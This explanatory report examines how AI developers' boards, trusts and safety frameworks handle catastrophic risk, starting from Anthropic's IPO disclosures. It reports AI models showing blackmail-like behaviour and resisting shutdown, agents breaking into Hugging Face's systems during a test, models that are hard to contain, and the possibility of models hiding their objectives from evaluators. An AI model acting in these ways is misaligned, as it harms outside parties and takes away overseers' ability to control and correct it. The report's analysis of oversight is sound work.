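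The nuclear industry had a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limits reactor owners' liability. The act now requires each owner to buy the available private insurance, and owners share the cost of larger accidents up to a fixed total. After a serious accident, victims can collect from this pool without proving negligence, but it might not cover all their losses.

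When a risk can't be insured, the board also loses an outside check on management. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company, demand better safeguards and charge more if it finds problems. Without an insurer, the board has to find that scrutiny elsewhere.

Anthropic has already had losses that its insurance didn't fully cover, including part of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company has also promised to cover some of other parties' losses without any upper limit. The day after that report, Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”*, relayed the reaction of the head of cyber insurance at Liberty, who evidently thought the industry should take notice.

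SpaceX disclosed that it doesn't usually insure its satellites, payloads or launch vehicles, according to Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors*. SpaceX knows roughly what a rocket costs and can choose to bear that loss itself, but an AI developer can't cover a loss that exceeds everything it owns.

### SpaceX and the large listed companies

SpaceX filed its prospectus on May 20, 2026, three months after merging with xAI, which develops the Grok models. The company presented itself to investors largely as an AI business. AI accounts for 93 percent of the $28.5 trillion market it hopes to serve, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026).

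SpaceX's AI warnings, as Moneywise summarizes them, cover false answers from models, attackers who corrupt training data, copyright lawsuits and the difficulty of integrating xAI. SpaceX also disclosed allegations that people had used its AI to make sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. The company could lose access to some markets because of regulators' inquiries, Satter, Wang and Dastin report. None of these is a catastrophic scenario. Moneywise's article condenses 38 pages, so it may leave out a brief mention of one, though reporters would probably have reported an extinction warning.

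Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in 2024 that there was perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of AI ending humanity, which is close to Amodei's range. So the two filings can't differ only because one chief executive is more worried than the other. Before the offering, former OpenAI employees wrote to investors about xAI's safety record, citing a report that only two or three people at xAI were working on safety in January. Steven Adler, one of the former employees, said that xAI seemed to have "historically under-invested" in controlling AI risks, according to an article posted by Encode, an AI policy group.

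Some large technology companies warned investors about AI risk well before ChatGPT. Microsoft warned in its 2018 annual report that algorithms might be flawed and data biased. Alphabet wrote in early 2019 that products using AI could raise ethical, technological and legal challenges. Later warnings are longer and cover more subjects. In its report for 2023, Meta listed misinformation, discrimination, copyright and cybersecurity among the dangers of its AI. But the Maastricht researchers found no warning of dangerous capabilities in the three companies' reports for 2024.

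| Scenario | Anthropic, October 2026 | SpaceX, May 2026 (as Moneywise summarizes it) | Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, reports on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes human control | Yes | Not mentioned | No sentence found on AI pursuing its own goals |
| AI helps someone cause mass deaths | Yes, with weapons | Not mentioned | Unclear, because the researchers' category also includes cyberattacks |
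| Human extinction | Yes, as an "existential" risk | Not mentioned | The researchers had no separate category |
| AI rapidly improves itself | Yes | Not mentioned | The researchers had no separate category |

The reports for 2024 are much older than Anthropic's prospectus, and these companies may have changed their wording since. They also depend less on AI. Alphabet could lose its AI business and still sell advertising, whereas Anthropic sells little except AI. That could justify a shorter warning about an accident, but not the absence of any warning about extinction, since extinction would end a company's other businesses as well. Demis Hassabis, who heads Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed a public statement in 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Alphabet's lawyers evidently didn't think this required the company to mention the risk in its annual report.

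OpenAI submitted its draft prospectus confidentially, so it could negotiate the wording with the SEC before the public saw it. The published version will be a useful comparison, because OpenAI's leaders have also warned publicly of human extinction.

### Candor, legal protection or marketing?

Readers disagree about why Anthropic wrote the warning. Mills calls the filing "unusually candid". A company that wanted only to look responsible could have written a general sentence about safety without disclosing that its models had broken into other organizations' systems, or that AI models, including its own, had shown behavior resembling blackmail and had tried to resist shutdown.

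The State of AI, a publication about the industry, argues that Anthropic's warning is more credible because it appears in a prospectus, and investors can sue if a prospectus is misleading. Before that, Anthropic could talk about extinction for years with few consequences, and doing so helped distinguish it from its competitors.

Legal liability makes the facts in a prospectus more trustworthy, but it has much less effect on the predictions. If Anthropic had invented or concealed an incident, investors might have a case. But shareholders usually sue because a company omitted or played down a danger, and hardly ever because a danger it warned about didn't happen. A lawyer can therefore add "could pose existential risks" with very little legal risk, even if nobody at the company believes it.

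The company also has a strong motive to warn, since risk factors can shield it from later lawsuits, as Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) points out. The motive is especially strong in an IPO, because a company is liable for a material misstatement or omission in its registration statement even if the mistake was innocent. The 1995 law that protects many forecasts doesn't cover IPOs, although judges have developed a similar protection for forecasts that come with specific warnings. Amodei had spoken publicly about catastrophe for years, so a prospectus that left it out would have given a future plaintiff an easy argument.

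The contrast with SpaceX probably also reflects Anthropic's willingness to discuss catastrophe, or its wish to be known for doing so. Legal caution alone doesn't explain it, because SpaceX faced the same securities law and Musk's remarks were just as public, yet SpaceX's lawyers seem to have reached a different conclusion.

The least flattering explanation for warning investors about catastrophe is that danger makes a product sound powerful. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the British politician Darren Jones described a debate ranging from fears of "the end of humanity" to claims of "marketing hype" before AI companies go public. Jones wanted governments to act in either case. The prospectus does contain a sales argument. In a letter to investors, the founders wrote that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good"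 and presented Anthropic as founded largely to avoid AI's dangers. Ortutay suggests that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways its main selling point.

Marketing could explain the founders' letter and perhaps the phrase about humanity. It is a poor explanation for the admission that Anthropic may become less able to tell whether its models are aligned, because that would worry most business customers.

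All three motives may have shaped the text, since founders, lawyers and communications staff each have a say in a prospectus. SEC records may provide better evidence. After an offering, the agency normally publishes its staff's comments on the filing and the company's replies. Companies must also make their confidential drafts public before they market the shares. Comparing the drafts could show whether the strongest warnings were there from the start or were added after the SEC staff raised questions.

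### Too weak or overblown?

Mowshowitz thinks the warning is too weak. He believes Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, so it treated misalignment mostly as an everyday technical problem and played down the danger "quite a lot". The wording partly supports him, since Anthropic was firmer about AI's benefits than about the risk of extinction. But a stronger warning would have depended on someone's judgment of the odds, and people inside the company probably disagree about them.

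Other critics think the language is already too strong. When news of the planned warning appeared in September, the software developer Reece (2026) wrote that he increasingly believed the risk to humanity was zero and that he was tired of "extreme rhetoric", though he still wanted AI companies to be careful. The computer scientist Newport argues in *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people* that agents built on language models are too uneven and limited in their abilities to become superintelligent on their own. He also suspects that a quasi-religious faith in technology has influenced the industry's leaders.

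In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei also criticizes people who think about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, which he calls "doomerism", and argues for a more careful discussion of the dangers. He and Newport object to a similar way of thinking but disagree about whether the danger is real.

Newport assumes that today's limits will last, which is risky when the technology is improving so fast. Even if he is right, his argument undermines only some of the warnings. A model that is good at biology could help someone make a pathogen without being superintelligent. A board that rejected every claim about extinction would still have to address Anthropic's statement that its models can already help people trying to develop biological weapons.

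On November 18, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders criticized Anthropic's conduct more than its wording. In a statement reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), they wrote that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". Anthropic usually answers that less careful companies would build it anyway. Investors can't settle that dispute by reading the risk factors, because a company can describe a danger accurately and still go ahead.

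## How AI developers' boards handle catastrophic risk

The boards of Anthropic and OpenAI are designed partly to keep investors from pushing either company into releases that its own experts consider dangerous. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, and a nonprofit foundation appoints all of OpenAI's. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX also train advanced models but have conventional boards.

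Under the companies' published safety procedures, executives normally decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's board must approve certain risk reports, but there is no well-documented case of the committee halting a release or the board rejecting a report. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days.

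### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests as well as their shareholders'. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to explain how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, their duty to shareholders would have required them to sell because his price was so high. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price. The board of an AI developer with this structure could likewise turn down a profitable release because of the danger to outsiders.

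The law allows boards to give up profit for safety but rarely compels them to. Delaware law protects the directors of a public benefit corporation if they make an informed and disinterested choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. It sets no rate at which they must trade profit for safety. A board could therefore defend either giving up $10 billion to avoid a small risk of mass death or taking the risk and keeping the money.

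Shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation can sue over how its directors balance competing interests if they together own the lesser of 2 percent of its shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, the threshold is about 24,100 shares, which many funds could buy quickly. Winning would be far harder than qualifying to sue, because the directors would only need to show that they had weighed the interests honestly.

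A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI began as one in Nevada and dropped the status in 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One vote per share, with 49.9% of the general vote in total |
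| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors, from a single share |

Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026, although one of those four seats needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

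The founders' share elects the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. In its prospectus, the company warns public investors that until then they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

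Neither investors nor founders can replace the trust's four directors in an ordinary election, but the trust has a board majority only when all four seats are filled. In early October, before the offering, it had three directors, who were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since a director resigned in May. The other three directors on the board were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. If the board had split evenly on whether to release a model, Dario Amodei would normally have decided.

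Insiders may also be able to overrule the trust. In the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls this "a kind of failsafe". Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. This is a safeguard if the trustees act foolishly, but a weakness if they want to delay a model that the founders and staff have spent a year working on.

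Outside shareholders would struggle to defend the trust. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that they can enforce the trust agreement only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.4 trillion. About a third of its stock has no vote, so the required stake would cost around $90 billion. Trustees, the company and the founders' company can also enforce the agreement, but they may be the parties in dispute.

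### What the trustees and directors know

The trust chooses directors and gives advice. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Before the offering, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's terms were secret for years, until Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus. Four days earlier, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque.

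The trustees are distinguished, but none made a career in AI safety. Neil "Buddy" Shah runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke once ran the Federal Reserve. The newest trustee, Christopher Stubbs, is an astrophysicist who advises the US government on defense technology. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

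One trustee's departure also raised a question about trustees' independence. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later want a senior job at the company has a reason not to annoy its executives, though nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee.

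Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, which in October consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article published by KSL. Narasimhan is a sensible choice because, as a drug company's chief executive, he knows a great deal about testing dangerous products before sale. But neither member has the background to check for himself whether a model has hidden its objectives during a test. Ellul and Yerramilli's findings on the expertise of bank directors suggest that a two-person committee without an AI specialist has too little expertise, unless it has its own technical advisers.

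The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify the committee before appointing a new trustee, so Amodei, whom the trust's directors supervise, learns of the choice before it takes effect.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

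OpenAI began as a nonprofit and moved its commercial work into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the company but can appoint and remove all of its directors. OpenAI agreed to that arrangement in a memorandum with California's attorney general, who had reviewed the restructuring because the nonprofit's assets are held for a charitable purpose.

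The memorandum also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee require changes to safety procedures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. No ordinary company's committee has this power. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained, the commercial company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. That is stricter than the balancing of interests required of a public benefit corporation.

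The weak point is that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofits, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." For that reason, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board.

Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board and the committee in September 2026, is the clearest example of a director who takes a catastrophic scenario seriously. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He also attends the commercial board's meetings but cannot vote.

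On the day his appointment to OpenAI's board was announced, Christiano wrote that AI could soon improve so quickly that people would permanently lose control of it, and that most people would then probably die. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Business Insider. He added that by joining the board he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's safety practices.

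Few company boards have a director who has publicly described the worst case in such terms, and Christiano has the technical knowledge to question a test result. His appointment ensures that someone will raise the subject, but he is only one member of one committee, and the committee may not act on it.

### The four conventional boards

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX have no outside body that appoints directors to protect the public. At Alphabet and Meta, founders hold most of the votes, and Musk held most of SpaceX's before it listed. A founder with a voting majority can ignore investors who want a faster release, and can also replace directors who want to delay it. Anthropic's founders can't use an ordinary election to replace the directors chosen by its trust.

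Unlike at the other developers, no one controls the shareholder vote at Microsoft, so its directors are the most exposed to ordinary investors, who could vote them out after a costly delay in releasing a model. Microsoft also sells many other products, so postponing one model would matter less to it than to Anthropic.

Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, negotiated for years with its parent company over a legal structure that would have limited Google's control of the laboratory's most powerful technology. The talks ended in 2021 without an agreement, The Wall Street Journal reported. Directors elected by Alphabet's shareholders therefore oversee DeepMind, along with search, advertising and the rest of the company's business.

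### From a test result to a release decision

A developer's safety framework sets out what its staff test for and who decides how to respond to the results. Suppose a test at OpenAI shows that a new model could help a beginner make a known biological weapon. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies this as a "High" capability and requires safeguards before release. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a response. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release.

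The board's committee can intervene during the release process or afterward, but the model can be released without its approval. This veto works only if members learn of a problem in time and understand it well enough to object. If their approval were required, management would have to convince them before releasing the model.

Anthropic's rules combine the two approaches. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans. But if the decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with other developers, the board and the trust must both approve the company's Risk Report.

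Suppose a model gives some help to people who want to make a weapon, but a competitor already sells one that gives almost as much. Releasing the new model would then add little danger. Each developer in a race can make that argument about the others, so the total risk can rise even though each step looks small. If each new model is 10 percent more dangerous than the last one on the market, after ten releases the newest will be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. Requiring directors to approve this kind of reasoning is one of the best features of any developer's framework.

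But Sharma asks who makes sure the company obtains the required approvals before it proceeds. Someone also has to decide whether a report "relies heavily" on the comparison. If the chief executive decides this, he also decides whether he needs the board's permission, so Sandlin and colleagues' warning about circular governance applies.

The other four companies' frameworks give directors less to do. The table uses versions published in 2025. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so the details may have changed.

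| Developer | What starts the process | Who decides | Role of the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests before each release, and periodic Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve some Risk Reports, as must the trust |
| OpenAI | A model reaches a "High" or "Critical" capability | Chief executive or a designated person | Foundation's committee can halt a release |
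| Google | A model comes close to a critical capability level | Internal councils | No specific decision |
| Microsoft | A model shows a high-risk capability | Executives or their delegates | General oversight |
| Meta | A model could enable a catastrophic outcome | Senior decision-makers in the company | No specific decision |
| xAI | A model fails safety tests, or a serious threat appears | Staff named as "risk owners" | No specific decision |

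A board without a specific role can still intervene, because directors can overrule any executive, but they first have to learn of the problem. Of the six companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI describe how a particular finding can lead to a decision by directors. The board committees that companies promised under the White House Accord could give the others a way to do this.

Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's prospectus that explicitly gives the board the final say on whether to release a dangerous model. The company's safety policy specifies who has the final say in some cases. In the rest, the board's authority depends on its general power over the chief executive, the same kind of power that OpenAI's directors tried to use in 2023.

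### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board formally had the power it needed, because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the business and investors could not vote its members out. Four of its six members took part in the decision, all except Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

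More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and offered them jobs. Many were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Four days after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI announced that he would return, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI found that the episode was caused by a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. But the same pressures would apply in a dispute over safety. Staff could still leave, a partner could still hire them, and the company's value would go with them. Directors who delayed a model would have to justify the delay to people who were losing money from it, based on a danger that had not yet hurt anybody.

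Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who voted to remove Altman, said in a 2024 podcast that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also accused Altman of giving the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, responded by citing the investigation's findings.

OpenAI's managers may have had an innocent reason for not telling the board about ChatGPT. They regarded it as a modest research preview of existing technology, and almost nobody predicted its success. A rule requiring managers to tell directors only about major launches would not have helped, because someone would have had to recognize beforehand that this launch was major.

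The committee's current power to halt a release could be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because a three-month delay doesn't force employees to choose between their leader and the board. At Anthropic, however, employees would have a formal power that OpenAI's staff lacked, since their Class E votes could help the founders overrule the trust.

### Have directors ever delayed a model?

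Since 2024, OpenAI's safety committee has had the authority to delay releases. In November 2025 the Associated Press asked its chair, Zico Kolter, whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, and he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential. There is still no well-documented example of it doing either.

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed a model that outsiders would be able to download and modify, saying the company needed more time for safety tests. Once such a model is public, its developer can't recall it. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to selected organizations because the model was good at finding security flaws. Neither decision reveals much about the directors, since either a cautious board or a cautious executive could have asked for it.

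Outsiders can't tell from the lack of a recorded veto whether the committee is effective. Executives may fix a problem because they expect an objection, or because the chair persuades them in a phone call. A committee that approved everything without reading it would leave the same public record. OpenAI could help outsiders tell the difference, without revealing secrets, by publishing how many releases the committee reviewed each year and how many it delayed or changed.

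There is better evidence that Anthropic's directors took part in loosening a rule. In February 2026 the company replaced a policy that had committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In the new version, the company warns that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. Earlier versions required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust, so the directors presumably approved this one.

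Lehman Brothers also raised its risk limits when they became inconvenient. The comparison is only partly fair, because Anthropic gave its reasons publicly and replaced the old rule with regular Risk Reports. A pause by one company might also achieve little if its rivals carried on. But the change replaced a commitment that a board could have enforced against managers with a judgment that managers usually make.

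### After the Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". It gave a board the same kind of evidence that the first 737 MAX crash gave Boeing's directors, an actual failure that resembled a possible disaster.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior and published its findings in August on what they did and why. The findings do not establish when OpenAI's safety committee learned of the break-in, how soon it met, or whether it ordered any change, and OpenAI has disclosed much less about how its directors responded than about what the agents did.

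The Foundation appointed Christiano about two months later. He cited recent incidents as evidence that training can lead AI agents to undermine human control, a danger that researchers had long discussed in theory. Given the timing, the board may have been responding to the break-in, but the Foundation could also have been recruiting him for months.

The incident showed a limit of any rule about releases, because the agents did their damage during a test. A committee focused on whether a finished model was safe to sell would have acted too late. OpenAI's committee can also change safety procedures, which could include the rules for testing, but it would have needed to ask before July how the company kept its agents isolated during an evaluation. A director could ask that without technical training, much as a director at Blue Bell could have asked for the listeria results.

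California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegation.

The state's case against OpenAI may reveal more about the board than anything the company has published. Because the state is suing the company, it doesn't have to prove that any director acted in bad faith, which shareholders would have to prove in an oversight suit. If the case survives the early stages, the state can demand internal documents. They might show that the committee knew the safeguards were weak and accepted the risk, or that nobody had told it.

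California's attorney general agreed to OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 partly because of the committee's powers. If the documents showed that the committee had played no part before or after the break-in, the state would have reason to doubt that agreement.

### Staff who doubt that models can be released safely

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 24, 2026) reported that many people at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than the ones they sell, which have proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only.

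OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold models back. In Axios's account, neither company mentioned directors.

Anthropic's point matters for boards because a company that uses a powerful model to write its code and run its research is exposed to the model's mistakes long before any customer is. The power to halt a release doesn't cover a model the company never intends to release. Anthropic's process formally includes plans for development as well as deployment, and SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to cover internal use. At OpenAI, whether the committee can oversee internal models depends largely on how broadly it interprets its power over safety procedures.

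These employees do have documented ways to reach directors. SB 53 requires quarterly reports to directors on employees' concerns. Anthropic promised in its 2024 safety policy to let employees take complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member, and OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline after the 2023 crisis.

No public document shows what has been reported through these channels. The law's quarterly reporting process protects people whose job includes assessing or managing the danger, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something strange may have to use a general hotline. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rivals now release several models a quarter, so a concern raised in the first week of a quarter could reach directors after the model in question was on sale.

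Employees who speak to a reporter may have found the internal channels useless, or may never have tried them. An Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI resigned publicly in September, accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives. Each board could usefully ask next for employees' concerns in their own words, and for the number of people who share them, because a summary by executives could easily reduce "we can't control this model" to "some staff raised questions about readiness".

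### Can the structures withstand pressure?

Supporters of these structures can point to the limits they place on ordinary investors. Amazon holds 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google holds 13.4 percent, but neither has general voting rights. A hedge fund can't buy shares, replace the board and demand that the company release a model before its tests are finished. If the trust's directors think a model is too dangerous, they can refuse to release it and keep their seats.

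Anthropic can also afford to delay a launch. Sharma suggests that before every launch, directors ask the finance chief what a 90-day pause would cost. By Zinner's figures, about $70.7 billion of the company's commitments fall due in the year after September 30, or roughly $17 billion in 90 days. Anthropic raised about $117 billion in its offering and the private share sale alongside it. Its existing products would keep bringing in revenue during a pause, so the pause would hurt growth much more than it would threaten survival.

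The opposing case begins with those same commitments, which total roughly $900 billion over a longer period. Anthropic ordered this computing power expecting to keep growing quickly. It can afford a short pause but might not be able to afford one of several years, and solving a problem with controlling advanced models could take that long. The suppliers who own nonvoting shares also have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay. Zinner notes that the existence of these rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

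Investors can also influence OpenAI's structure before they buy shares, without a vote, by declining to pay the asking price. A legal scholar told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

Competition puts pressure on every developer, whatever its legal form. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell, asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI will keep their guardrails when Chinese models answer questions that theirs refuse. Even when a trust protects directors from shareholders, they may decide against a delay because they believe it would only let a less careful developer take the lead. Directors who care deeply about safety may find that argument more persuasive than any appeal to profit.

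Much then depends on who the trustees and founders are. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Relying on the founders is a similar gamble, because they will hold a majority of Anthropic's general vote for as long as enough of them stay. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once the founders leave, but their departure could take decades, and Christiano fears that people could lose control of AI in the near term.
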